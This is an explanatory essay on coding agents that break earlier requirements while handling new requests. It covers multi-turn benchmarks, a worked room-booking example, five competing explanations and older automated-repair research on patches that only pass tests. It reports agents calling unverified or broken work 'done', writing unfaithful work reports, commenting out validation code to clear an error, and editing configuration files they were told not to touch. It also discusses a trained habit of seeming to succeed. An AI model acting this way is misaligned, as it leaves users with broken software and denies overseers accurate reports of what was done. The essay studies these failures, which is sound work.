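# Do coding agents silently break requirements they previously satisfied?

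## What it means to break a requirement silently

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository (a program's files and their change history), edits those files, runs commands and tests, and reports back when it considers a request done. Users usually ask for a feature, try it, ask for another, and change their minds about the first. Each new edit builds on code from earlier edits, so it can undo something an earlier request established. If the agent's final message covers only the new feature, the user may not find out about the break for a long time.

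Researchers were slow to study what coding agents break while resolving an issue. In March 2026, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman complained in *TDAD* that benchmarks, the standard task sets developers use to compare agents, still measured almost only whether the agent resolved the issue.

### One request, and then another

The model runs inside a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and manages its conversation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory and the user's message. The model then either requests a tool call, such as a shell command that runs the tests, or writes a message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt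 and queries the model again. If it writes a message to the user, the turn ends. A single request from the user can involve hundreds of tool calls before the turn ends.

Nothing in this loop checks the closing message against the code. The turn ends when the model stops calling tools, so the word "done" shows only that it stopped.

When a second request arrives, the edited files are still there. The agent is usually expected to keep earlier features working as it adds new ones, as in *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark built on growing web applications. Whether the conversation also carries over depends on the setup. In a continuing conversation, the prompt for the new request includes the earlier messages and tool calls. A model can only take in so much text at once, so Codex eventually replaces a long history with a shorter stand-in, a step Bolin calls compaction. In a fresh conversation, the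 agent gets the new request and the current code, but not the earlier conversation.

Experiments differ in whether the agent keeps its conversation from one request to the next. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps one workspace and one agent session running through 5 to 15 rounds of requests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives an agent 20 requests on one codebase, but opens a new conversation for each and never tells the agent that the requests form a series.

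### Tests, and why graders hide them

A test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) established the practice of using tests to grade language models on real repositories. They collected changes that developers had made to 12 Python projects, ran the tests before and after each change, and kept a change as a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. These fail-to-pass tests check whether an agent did what was requested. A median of 51 other tests per task check whether existing functionality still works.

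Researchers now call the second group pass-to-pass tests. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) states that, for the two groups to be trustworthy, the fail-to-pass tests must fail and the pass-to-pass tests must pass on the starting code, and all of them must pass on a solution known to be right. Without the check on the starting code, an agent could earn credit for a feature that already existed.

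A requirement here is a behavior the software must show, or a rule the code must obey, because a user asked for it or because it already held. In SWE-bench, each task was a single request, graded once, on code that humans had written. A series of requests needs cumulative tests, which run after each request and check the new requirement along with every earlier one still in force. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reruns a baseline suite for whatever worked before the first request, and counts a stage as correct only if the baseline and all the requirements so far pass together. Software teams have long done something similar with a regression suite, a stored set of tests they rerun after each change.

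Graders hide their tests from the agent because an agent that could read them could write code that handles only the tested inputs, and an agent that could edit them could delete the ones that fail. Shen and colleagues had reviewers look for shortcuts of the first kind, such as hard-coding the expected outputs. Cuadron and Gupta run their grader in a separate container that receives only the agent's committed code. They also don't tell the agent whether its code passed, since a developer who leaves an agent to work alone wouldn't tell it either. This lets them measure whether the agent can tell that its own work is correct.

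A failed hidden test is good evidence that the agent made a mistake, but not proof, because the test may check for something the request never mentioned. Cuadron and Gupta had models from three families compare every request with its tests, and dropped or rewrote requests until all three models accepted the wording. Even so, when another model re-examined the doubtful failures, it traced 795 of 4,787 failed requests to a test that was stricter than the request or conflicted with it.

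### A room-booking program in five requests

An invented example helps to keep the different failures apart. A company has a small program for booking meeting rooms, and someone gives a coding agent five requests in order:

1. Store all times in UTC, the international reference time.
2. Reject overlapping bookings. Two bookings of one room overlap if each starts before the other ends.
3. Add recurring bookings, such as every Tuesday at nine.
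4. Export the bookings to CSV, a plain-text table format.
5. Let shared rooms overlap.

The agent handles the first two requests correctly. For request 3, it rewrites the booking function to treat a single booking as a series of length one. Recurring bookings work, but the new function writes straight to the database and skips the overlap check, so the program now accepts any booking, even if it overlaps another. For request 4, the agent writes a routine that turns bookings into CSV and tries it on a hand-made list, but never connects it to the export command. For request 5, it adds a "shared" setting for rooms. It reports "done" after every request.

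| Requirement | After request 2 | After request 3 | After request 4 | After request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. UTC times | works | works | works | works |
| 2. No overlaps | works | fails: regression | fails: inherited | ordinary rooms fail: inherited; shared rooms: superseded |
| 3. Recurring bookings | – | works | works | works |
| 4. CSV export | – | – | fails: silent miss | fails: inherited |
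| 5. Shared rooms overlap | – | – | – | works |

The overlap rule's failure at request 3 is a regression because the rule worked before a change and failed after it. To establish this, a grader needs two test runs, one on the code before the change and one on the code after. Existing tests can miss a regression. Suppose the agent had kept the check for single bookings and skipped it only for recurring ones. The old overlap test would still pass, although a user would say that the rule no longer held. Only a new test that tries a recurring booking in an occupied slot would expose the failure. Cuadron and Gupta found cases like this in 78 of the 1,329 failed requests that their judge model labeled as regressions. In those 78, no test of earlier behavior failed, but a test written for the new request revealed the regression.

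The CSV export is a silent miss, Cuadron and Gupta's term for a request that the agent submits as done even though the code fails the hidden tests for that request. It is not a regression, because the export never worked. Counting it as one overstates how much working code agents break.

A failure is inherited when an earlier requirement is already failing in the code from which a later request starts. The overlap failure is inherited at request 4, which did not cause it. By request 5 the program has two inherited failures, one in the overlap rule, which once worked, and one in the export, which never did. A benchmark that records only "the program fails its cumulative tests after request 5" does not distinguish the two and, worse, attributes them to request 5, even though the agent did what was requested there. Cuadron and Gupta therefore do not count tests against a request if they were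 already failing when it began. Shen and colleagues avoid the problem in their multi-round runs by ending each run at its first failure, but this means they never observe what an agent builds on top of an unnoticed mistake.

Request 5 supersedes requirement 2 for shared rooms, so the software should no longer meet it there. Requirement 2 still applies to ordinary rooms, where it remains broken. The test for request 5 passes only because the program no longer refuses overlaps anywhere.

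Graders have to update their tests when a user changes a requirement. In one *EvoCode-Bench* task, the agent builds a data-processing tool that at first stores SHA-256 checksums (short fingerprints of files) in separate files. Round 5 requires a different kind of checksum, stored in a central list, and round 10 renames the field that holds it. The old tests would mark correct work as broken, so Shen and colleagues replace the obsolete checks with checks for the new behavior. They use the label "stale superseded behavior" when an agent's code keeps doing what the user has since changed, as the program would if it still refused overlaps in shared rooms after request 5.

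### Three meanings of "silently"

In the narrowest sense, a requirement breaks silently when all visible tests (those the agent can find and run) still pass. Suppose the agent checked request 2 with a throwaway script and added no permanent test. Its changes for request 3 could then break what request 2 asked for while every visible test passes.

Visible tests can even lead an agent to break requirements. Cuadron and Gupta trace a case in lkml, an open-source Python library, where two early requests called for output without a colon after a name. The repository's older tests still required the colon. When those tests failed during the next request, which was unrelated, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 put the colon back, breaking both previously satisfied requirements. It then reported, accurately, that all 87 tests passed.

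"Silently" can also mean that the agent does not notice. Often no test fails in these cases, but an agent can also see a test fail and dismiss it as an old, unrelated problem. An agent can also notice the missing overlap check without a failing test, by rereading its own edit. Researchers can't tell from the final code whether the agent noticed, so they have to read its commands, their outputs and the messages it wrote along the way.

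The last sense concerns the work report, the agent's own account of what it changed, checked and achieved. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, divide these reports into claims, or checkable statements, and call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or fail to support it. In their opening example, a user complains of missing database tables. The agent adds code to create them and says the tables will now exist in time. This claim is false because the agent's routine discards every database command it receives, and the same errors return after a restart.

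A report can be true and still omit something the user needs to know. After request 3, "I added recurring bookings and the tests pass" would be true, but it would not tell the user that the overlap rule was gone. If the agent added that existing bookings behave as before, the report would go from incomplete to unfaithful, because the agent never checked this. "The CSV export works" would also be unfaithful after request 4, since the agent had checked only an unconnected routine. An agent that fails a request can still report the failure honestly, for example by writing "the export command is not connected yet."

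### What the agent could have known

Whether the agent is at fault for request 3 depends partly on what was in its prompt. Unless compaction has removed them, the words "reject overlapping bookings" are still in the prompt in a continuing conversation, so the agent had the instruction and didn't apply it.

In a fresh conversation, the agent has only the code and its history. It can tell from the overlap check that the program refuses overlapping bookings, but not whether a user asked for that or an earlier programmer just happened to write it that way.

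A second case from Cuadron and Gupta raises the same doubt. In cleo, a Python library for command-line programs, request 8 added three decorators, which are markers that a programmer attaches to a function. Two of them had to register a command even when used alone. Request 9 asked that all three work when stacked on one function, and did not mention their use alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, starting afresh, searched the history for earlier expectations and found that the previous commit had only just introduced the decorators. That commit was its own work on request 8, but it concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve." It then redesigned the decorators. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed.

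The inference was understandable, and four of the other nine models broke the same two tests on their first attempts. But the remaining five kept the old behavior when given the same request. An agent that preserved existing behavior by default could tell from the code what to keep.

A regression can also remove the evidence that the requirement existed. If an agent removes the overlap check from the booking function while handling request 3, an agent that starts request 4 with no memory of the earlier work sees a program that accepts every booking. Only the change history suggests that the program used to reject some. Request 5 is a later clue, because there is little reason to allow overlapping bookings for shared rooms unless they are forbidden for other rooms.

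Written instructions in the repository reduce the difference between the two kinds of conversation. In some of Shen and colleagues' tasks, the lasting requirements are in a project file such as AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for agents, and the user may say only that the file has changed. An agent that starts afresh can then read the overlap rule as an explicit instruction if it opens the file.

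A silent break matters most when nobody reviews each change. A developer who read the edit for request 3 would have a fair chance of noticing that it removed the overlap check, and could then fix it by restoring a line or two. Yang and colleagues describe developers who instead hand over a task and later use the agent's report to decide what to check closely. Agents that continue the work in a new conversation also depend on such records. Five reports of "done" give neither the developer nor the new agent a reason to check the booking function, so the fault may go unnoticed until two groups arrive for the same room.

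## Five accounts of why earlier requirements fail

Researchers and developers offer at least five explanations for a failure like the lost overlap rule in the room-booking program. Several can be true of the same project, since one may explain how a rule first breaks and another why it stays broken. But their remedies differ, from retraining the model to writing more tests, and each explanation implies a prediction that can be tested.

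### Preserving old behavior is a separate skill

Shen et al. and Feng et al. argue that an agent can be good at carrying out the latest request but bad at keeping everything else working. The latest request describes what to build and roughly when to stop, but the agent has no comparable list of what must stay the same. To add recurring bookings safely, the agent has to work out which rules the booking function enforces and whether its rewrite still enforces them. Shen et al. write that agents must preserve a "running contract" that covers files, tests, dependencies and earlier corrections.

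Mistakes also last longer in software than in conversation, where a chatbot can correct a poor answer in its next message. Later code depends on the file layouts, data formats and interfaces that a coding agent chooses. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend training agents on corrections, conflicting requests and migrations from old systems, which single coding tasks rarely involve.

Feng and colleagues divide the work into adding new behavior, restoring everything the user has requested after a failure, and preserving that behavior through later edits. An agent that stops once the latest complaint goes away stops too early, because other requirements may still be failing. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists an extreme case in which an agent cleared a type error by silently commenting out the validation code and leaving "TODO" notes in its place. Feng and colleagues also find that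 models are good at different parts of this work. Two versions of DeepSeek's Flash model finish the same number of tasks, but one is better at repairing failures and the other at preserving working behavior.

Agents would fail more often on a long series of requests than on a single one even if preserving earlier behavior were not a separate skill. An agent with an independent 95% chance of satisfying each of 20 requests satisfies all 20 only about 36% of the time. Falling success over a series is therefore weak evidence that preservation is a separate skill. Unlike the other accounts, this one predicts that agents will break working behavior even when they start from correct code, the conversation is short and they complete the new request. It also implies that some models will be good at completing new requests but bad at preserving earlier ones, so improving on single requests won't be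 enough to solve the problem.

### Agent code becomes hard to change safely

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, attribute the failures to the design of the code. An agent chooses a design before it knows the later requirements, and a design that suits the current request may suit the next one badly. One of their tasks is a program that searches source code, at first only in Python. Later requests add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic into the core of the program faces large rewrites each time languages are added, which it could have avoided by starting with a general interface for reading any language.

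Orlanski and colleagues observe that agents tend to patch new logic into existing functions rather than split it among smaller ones. Each patch may pass every test, but the function grows until an edit for one case can easily break another. Duplicated code carries a similar risk. Suppose the agent copied the overlap check into separate functions for single, recurring and imported bookings. All three would work at first. If a later request changed how the program stores times, the agent would have to update every copy, and any it missed would compare times incorrectly and miss overlaps.

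*SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that maintain software, uses the same idea when it defines code as maintainable if future modifications to it work. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, cites practitioners, including Sentry's chief technology officer, who find that AI makes it easy to start a project but produces bloated code that slows development later.

If code deterioration is the cause, agents should have trouble building on agent-written code even when it passes all earlier tests. Human-written code with the same behavior should be easier to build on, and its advantage should grow as the agent keeps extending its own version. The weak point of this account is its assumption that agents find messy code as hard to change as people do. An agent that can search a whole repository in seconds for copies of a check may have less trouble with duplicated code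 than a person would.

### Agents build on mistakes nobody caught

Cuadron and Gupta think agent-written code is nearly as good to build on as human-written code, provided someone has checked it. They think problems start when an agent makes a mistake that its own tests miss. An agent that misreads a request is likely to misread it again when it writes the tests, so the mistake goes unnoticed and the code for the next request builds on it.

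Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, which separates two kinds of burden. The first is "code debt", code that works but is hard to build on, and the remedy is to write better code. The second is inherited failures, which need to be stopped from carrying forward. In an example from python_unidiff, a library that reads records of changes between file versions, an agent's first change split the input into lines in a way that failed the hidden tests. The same agent succeeded at the next task when it started from the developers' version of that change, but when it started from its own version, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

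An uncaught mistake can do damage in two ways. The first, which nobody disputes, is that the mistake persists. The overlap rule stays broken during request 4 however well the agent writes the export. The second, stronger claim is that old mistakes make new features fail. Suppose request 6 asked for each room's free hours, and the agent subtracted the length of every booking from the working day. The result would be right only if bookings never overlapped, so the broken overlap rule would make the new feature fail.

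Unlike deterioration, this account predicts that once the inherited code passes all earlier tests, agents will do as well on their own code as on human code, and a repaired mistake will do no further harm. A fair comparison has to give the agent the same request from both starting points. Otherwise, failures caused by a hard stretch of the project may seem to come from an earlier mistake.

Uncaught mistakes explain how failures spread better than how they begin. In the booking program, the code was correct until the change for request 3 broke the overlap rule. Cuadron and Gupta themselves report that, for all but one of the models they tested, the most common cause of failure was breaking behavior that the request did not ask to change. We would expect this result if preserving existing behavior is a separate skill.

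### Earlier instructions lose their hold

Even if the overlap rule is still in the prompt at request 3, much code and test output now follows it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) argues that this dilutes the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier text as the model produces each new word. The paper finds that prohibitions weaken while positive requirements hold. A model may include a required incident number but break its rule against bullet points in the same reply. One plausible reason is that the number appears in every earlier reply, so the model has a recent example to copy, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves nothing to copy.

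*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) distinguishes recalling a fact from acting on a standing rule when it applies. Models are much worse at the second, and their performance on it declines as the conversation grows. An agent might therefore correctly say, when asked, that bookings may not overlap, and still write a function that lets them. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis for agents that steer a robot arm around an obstacle over hundreds of steps, and argues that a stronger model does not remove the problem. Its harness stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks the route before the arm moves.

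If this account is right, restating a rule just before the next request should prevent many breaks. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that making an instruction more prominent improved compliance. But prohibitions on commas and certain words were among the instructions that models kept best, contrary to Gamage's pattern. Reminders are an imperfect test because they would help both an agent that had lost track of the rule and one that never thought to check old behavior. A better test would add irrelevant text to the conversation and leave the code and the request unchanged. If breaks became more common, the length of the conversation would be the likely cause.

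Forgotten instructions can't explain every broken requirement. Cuadron and Gupta's agents start each request afresh, so they have no earlier instructions to forget, yet they still break earlier behavior. Shen and colleagues also caution against blaming context length alone. A longer memory doesn't help an agent that can't tell which requirements still apply and which the user has replaced.

It is also hard to tell in practice when an agent has lost track of an instruction. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* describes an agent that was explicitly told not to modify any existing code but changed core configuration files, and the system failed to boot. The incident alone does not show whether the agent lost track of the instruction or overrode it to finish the task.

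### It is ordinary regression

Programmers broke working features long before coding agents existed. Software teams guard against this with regression suites and continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests the software after every change. On one account, a project without those protections will lose old behavior whoever writes the code, and an agent only makes it happen faster.

Pragmatic Coders' *AI Doesn’t Lower Code Quality. It Exposes Process Gaps* argues that teams adopted short development cycles to cope with uncertainty rather than slow coding. Teams start from wrong assumptions, their priorities shift and feedback reaches them late. According to the article, AI removes none of these problems and turns uncertain plans into code sooner. Quality controls therefore have to keep pace with delivery, and changing course is still easiest before a feature ships. Thinslices'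 *Why code quality still matters in the era of AI* adds that AI amplifies whatever practices a team already has, so clean, well-tested code lets the team move fast.

Teams often measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests execute, but *Quality standards for AI-generated code* (2025) points out that coverage can't show whether the code contains every behavior it needs. Tests can execute only code that exists. If no test exercised the overlap check, deleting it would raise coverage, because the program would contain fewer untested lines. The guide recommends keeping a list of required behaviors and known failure conditions alongside the coverage percentage.

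This account predicts that most breaks would disappear, with no change to the model, if a project had a permanent test for every requirement and rejected any change that failed one. It also predicts that human developers with equally poor tests would break requirements about as often as agents do. The first prediction is plausible under any account, because a test can catch a break whatever caused it. Comparing agents with humans would test whether agents have a special problem, but Thinslices argues from a year of using these tools in production, which can't show how people would have handled the same changes.

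Somebody also has to keep the tests up to date. In the lkml case, outdated tests led the agent to break two requirements it had already met.

### Sincere error or trained habit

None of these accounts explains why the agent reports that everything is fine. Cuadron and Gupta's findings suggest that the agent fails to notice the fault rather than hiding it. Their agents trust their own tests and, when asked to review a finished implementation, can barely tell whether it is correct.

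*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes the case for a trained habit. It describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early, and calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking". The suspected cause is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the grader can't easily check the work, seeming to finish may score as well as finishing, and admitting a gap may lower the score.

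In one of the post's examples, the user asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a task to finish. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, much as the booking agent left its CSV routine unconnected. The existing tests passed because they didn't run the new code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the user asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said it had not.

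Yang and colleagues describe a related case in which a training signal did reward the appearance of success. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict tool outputs learned to insert assurances that things had worked. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its predictions became no more accurate.

The two sides are closer than they appear. The Redwood post does not allege deliberate lying and allows that some cases may be innocent mistakes. It also draws mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced, and on unusually difficult tasks. When *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter from an AI lab objected to its mood, not to any particular claim. One point in that exchange was that current models do not actively reason about their training in order to earn reward, but a habit doesn't require such reasoning. The post also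 suggests how training could produce sincere errors. If failing tests went with low reward, models may have learned to avoid the thorough tests that would expose their mistakes.

Counting false reports won't settle the dispute. An agent that thinks its work is unfinished usually keeps working, so even honest reports will err toward optimism. Checking what the agent had seen when it wrote each report would help. If false reports are sincere errors, they should occur mainly where no failure was visible, and the agent should correct its report once it sees a failing test. If they come from a trained habit, they should occur even after the agent has seen a failure. In another of the post's examples, a setup script printed errors and the agent reported that the task was done. A broken earlier requirement often produces no such warning, so an agent may fail to mention it by mistake, even if it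 overclaims about the current request out of habit.

### Where the accounts part

| Question | "Yes" favors | "No" favors |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents often break working behavior when they start from correct code in a short conversation? | preservation as a separate skill | uncaught mistakes or lost instructions |
| If all earlier tests pass, is agent-written code still a worse base than human-written code? | deteriorating code | uncaught mistakes |
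| Does irrelevant text in the conversation cause more breaks? | lost instructions | any of the other accounts |
| Do human developers with the same tests break as much? | ordinary regression | a weakness particular to agents |
| Do agents report success after seeing evidence of failure? | a trained habit of claiming completion | sincere error |

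## What program repair research showed about patches that pass their tests

Before coding agents existed, researchers built tools that repaired bugs automatically. Many of the repairs passed every test but broke something the tests did not cover. These tools didn't converse with users or write reports, so lost instructions and a trained habit of claiming success can't explain their failures. The failures therefore give a fair idea of how much harm comes just from accepting any change that passes its tests.

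### How generate-and-validate repair works

One widely studied method is generate-and-validate repair. The tool receives a faulty program and its tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. The tests that already pass serve as the regression suite. Smith, Barr and colleagues explain the procedure in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015):

1. Locate suspect code. The tool runs the tests, records which statements each one executes, and concentrates on statements that run during a failing test.
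2. Produce candidate patches, or changes to the code. GenProg, a well-known tool, deletes suspect statements or inserts copies of statements from elsewhere in the program. Programs tend to repeat themselves, so logic that is wrong in one place may be right in another.
3. Validate the candidates. The tool applies each patch, reruns the tests and accepts a patch if the failing test now passes and the regression suite still does.

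The tools differ mainly in how they search for patches. GenProg scores candidates by the tests they pass, then combines and alters the better ones. RSRepair tries single edits at random, and AE searches in a fixed order. All three typically stop at the first patch that passes every test.

Suppose the room-booking program has a small bug in its overlap check, so that it refuses a booking that starts exactly when another ends:

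```python
def book(room, start, end):
    for b in bookings(room):
        if start <= b.end and b.start <= end:   # both should be <
            raise Conflict
    save(room, start, end)

def test_back_to_back():      # fails: the second booking is refused
    book("A", 9, 10)
    book("A", 10, 11)

def test_two_rooms():         # passes
    book("A", 9, 10)
    book("B", 9, 10)
```

The right repair replaces both `<=` signs with `<`. But deleting the whole `for` loop also makes both tests pass, because neither test covers booking an occupied room. GenProg could easily delete the loop, but it could produce the right condition only if a suitable line already existed elsewhere in the program. A third test checking that such a booking is refused would rule out the deletion.

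Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, describe a real patch of this kind. A Java charting library threw an error when drawing a chart with no dataset. The repair tool jKali inserted `if (true) return;` at the top of the drawing method, so the method no longer drew anything. The failing test and a related passing test checked only that drawing caused no error, so the patch passed both.

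### What the 2015 studies found

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined patches that three tools had produced for a set of 105 bugs in C programs. They reran the tests on the patched programs and judged by hand whether each passing patch fixed its bug. For every passing patch that didn't, they wrote a new test to expose the fault.

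| Tool | Patches examined | Passed the visible tests | Passed, but only deleted functionality | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

Most of the patches failed even the tests that the tools had supposedly used to accept them. The tools had accepted them because the test setup was faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only the program's exit code, not its output. For the programming language PHP, the developers' test script was written in PHP, and the setup ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore crash the test script, and the setup counted some of those crashes as passes.

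An overfitting patch passes the available tests but is wrong, so a wrong patch that fails those tests is not overfitting. Depending on the tool, 89% to 95% of the patches that passed were wrong. The tools produced no correct patch for 92% to 98% of the bugs they reportedly tackled.

Nearly all the passing patches amounted to deleting a statement or block, or exiting a function or the program early. Qi and colleagues found the same pattern as in the booking example. A test triggered a check that was too strict, no test depended on the check working, and the patch removed it. In libtiff, this reopened a security hole that let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. Other patches left programs unable to do basic jobs such as decompressing files.

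Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality, to test how well deletion alone would work. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return, or removes code. On the 105 bugs, Kali did at least as well as the more elaborate searches. It found passing patches for 27 bugs, as many as AE and more than GenProg's 18, and correct patches for three, again as many as AE.

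Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches either. Qi and colleagues repaired the test setup, added their new tests and reran GenProg on each bug for which it had produced a wrong patch. It produced 13 patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they added tests to rule those out too, GenProg produced no patches. The tests blocked the wrong repairs, but the small set of edits GenProg could make rarely included a correct one.

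The collection also counted old behavior as broken when developers had replaced it on purpose. This was the case for 36 of the 105 "bugs", so they contained no fault to repair. The same flaw recurs in studies of coding agents.

Smith and colleagues measured correctness with held-out tests, which were hidden from the repair tools, so they needed programs with two thorough and independent sets of tests. They used 778 faulty versions of six small programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers, which students had submitted in a beginners' C course. The repair tools used the instructor's tests, which were based on the written assignment. Software generated most of the held-out tests by analyzing a correct solution and creating inputs to exercise every branch.

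GenProg found a passing patch for 59.9% of the faulty versions and RSRepair for 57.1%. For both tools, the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. The tools didn't necessarily break anything, since the student's program may have failed the same tests before the repair. To check, Smith and colleagues compared each patched program with its unpatched version. When a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg's patches made little difference on average, while RSRepair's often made the program worse.

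Patches were better when the tests covered more of the required behavior. They were also better when a person had written the tests from the requirements than when the tests were generated from the code, even though the generated tests reached every branch. This suggests that checking whether code does what it is meant to do is a stronger safeguard than executing every line.

The students' fixes also overfitted, and by this measure the tools did no worse than the students. This somewhat supports the view that agents' failures are ordinary regressions. But the students were beginners writing programs of a couple of dozen lines, and they saw only how many tests they had passed, so we can infer little about professional developers from this result.

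*Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (2025) repeats the comparison ten years later and finds that repair guided by visible tests now raises the held-out pass rate on average. Some patches still overfit and do harm despite the average improvement.

### Incomplete fixes and new regressions

A wrong patch may leave part of the bug in place, or it may break something that worked. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, define the difference by sorting a program's possible inputs. Let *B* be the inputs that the faulty program handles wrongly and *C* those it handles correctly. A patch repairs some part *R* of *B* and breaks some part *K* of *C*. A perfect patch repairs all of *B* and breaks nothing, which leaves three ways to overfit:

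| Kind of overfitting patch | Definition | Example in the booking program |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete fix | *R* is only part of *B*; *K* is empty | Accepts back-to-back bookings only when they meet at ten o'clock |
| Introduced regression | *R* is all of *B*; *K* is not empty | Deletes the overlap check |
| Both | *R* is only part of *B*; *K* is not empty | Skips the overlap check for every booking that starts at ten |

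All three patches pass both tests in the example. The first would be a silent miss if an agent submitted it as done.

Yu and colleagues measured how common these problems were with Nopol, a Java repair tool that fixes faulty conditions by using a mathematical solver to compute a condition that satisfies the tests. Nopol produced 42 patches for 224 real bugs. Further tests, generated automatically, exposed faults in 26 of them: 7 were incomplete fixes, 13 introduced regressions and 6 did both. Yu and colleagues read the remaining 16 patches by hand and judged only two correct. The generated tests had missed the other 14 wrong patches, so the counts of each kind are minimums.

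Giving Nopol the generated tests from the start might not have helped, because each test needs a correct expected output. EvoSuite, the test generator in this study, runs the existing program and records its output as the expected one, even when that output is wrong. Yu and colleagues illustrate the risk with a function that should add two numbers but subtracts when the first is 10. The generated test for 5 and 5 has the correct expected output, 10, but the test for 10 and 8 has 2 instead of 18, so any repair that passes it has to keep the bug.

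UnsatGuided tries to discard such tests. It adds the generated tests one at a time and runs Nopol after each addition to look for a patch that passes all the tests so far. If Nopol can't find one within a time limit, UnsatGuided drops the new test on the assumption that it contradicts the developers' tests.

UnsatGuided usually reduced regressions but rarely improved incomplete fixes. It reduced regressions in 16 of the 19 patches that had them, and removed all the detected regressions in six patches. It made regressions worse for two bugs. Of the 13 incomplete fixes, two improved, two got worse and nine stayed the same. Only one wrong patch became fully correct.

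This happens because the tests take their expected outputs from the old program. Those outputs are right for inputs the old program handled correctly, so tests that record them protect working behavior. But they are wrong for inputs affected by the bug, so they can't show what the repaired program should do, and generating more tests in the same way doesn't help.

Even protection against regressions does not guarantee a correct repair. In an earlier version of the study, *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), Yu, Martinez and colleagues also tried a generate-and-validate tool. They collected all the passing patches the tool found within the time limit and chose the one that failed the fewest generated tests, assuming that the best patch disturbs existing behavior least. This method changed which patch was chosen, but the new choice was seldom more correct.

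This is partly good news for coding agents. Before rewriting the booking function for request 3, an agent could generate tests that record what the function does, including its refusal of overlapping bookings. The rewrite that lost this rule would then fail those tests, even if the agent didn't know a user had asked for the rule. But tests generated after request 3 would record accepting overlaps as correct, so fixing the inherited failure would make them fail. Even tests generated before request 3 would need updating when request 5 allowed overlapping bookings for shared rooms.

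### Filtering out bad patches

Other researchers looked for ways to detect a bad patch without knowing the right answer. Xiong and colleagues reasoned that a good patch should barely change how the program runs on a test that already passed, but clearly change how it runs on a test that failed. The jKali patch fails this check because, on the passing test, the original program drew a chart and the patched program drew nothing, although the test passed both times.

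To measure the change, they record the sequence of statements that a test executes before and after the patch. If *a* and *b* are the two sequences, the distance between them is

distance(*a*, *b*) = 1 − (length of their longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer sequence).

Identical runs have a distance of 0, and runs with no statement in common have a distance of 1. The filter rejects a patch if it changes any passing test's run by a distance of 0.25 or more, or by at least the average distance for the failing tests. The filter also runs new, randomly generated inputs. These have no known correct output, so the filter estimates whether each would pass or fail from the existing test with the most similar run.

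Xiong and colleagues tried the filter on 139 patches from several repair tools. It rejected 62 of the 110 incorrect patches (56%) and none of the 29 correct ones. However, it did reject some correct patches written by human developers. A developer may replace a whole algorithm and still get the same results, which the repair tools of the time seldom did but coding agents do routinely. For example, treating a single booking as a series of length one, as in request 3, would change the execution path of every booking test even if the agent had kept the overlap rule. A filter of this kind would therefore probably raise many false alarms on agents' work.

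Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, instead looked for behavior that is wrong in any program. Their tool, Opad, uses fuzzing, making many small random changes to the inputs of existing tests and running the program on the results. It then checks for crashes and memory errors, such as reading memory that the program has already released. Because real programs often contain unrelated bugs, Opad rejects a patch only if the patched program crashes or misuses memory on an input where the old program did not, or does so more than before.

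On 45 bugs in seven large C systems, Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches, or 75%. The higher figure doesn't show that Opad is the better filter, because the two studies used different patches and programming languages. Opad is well suited to C programs, where deleting a safety check often causes a memory error. It is less suited to a booking program, where deleting the overlap check lets two meetings be booked in the same room without causing a crash.

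Filtering also did little to increase the number of correct repairs. With Opad, SPR, a more capable repair tool, correctly fixed 12 bugs instead of 11. Rejecting a bad patch leads to a correct repair only if the tool can generate a correct patch and does so before generating another bad one that passes the filter.

### The same problem in coding agents

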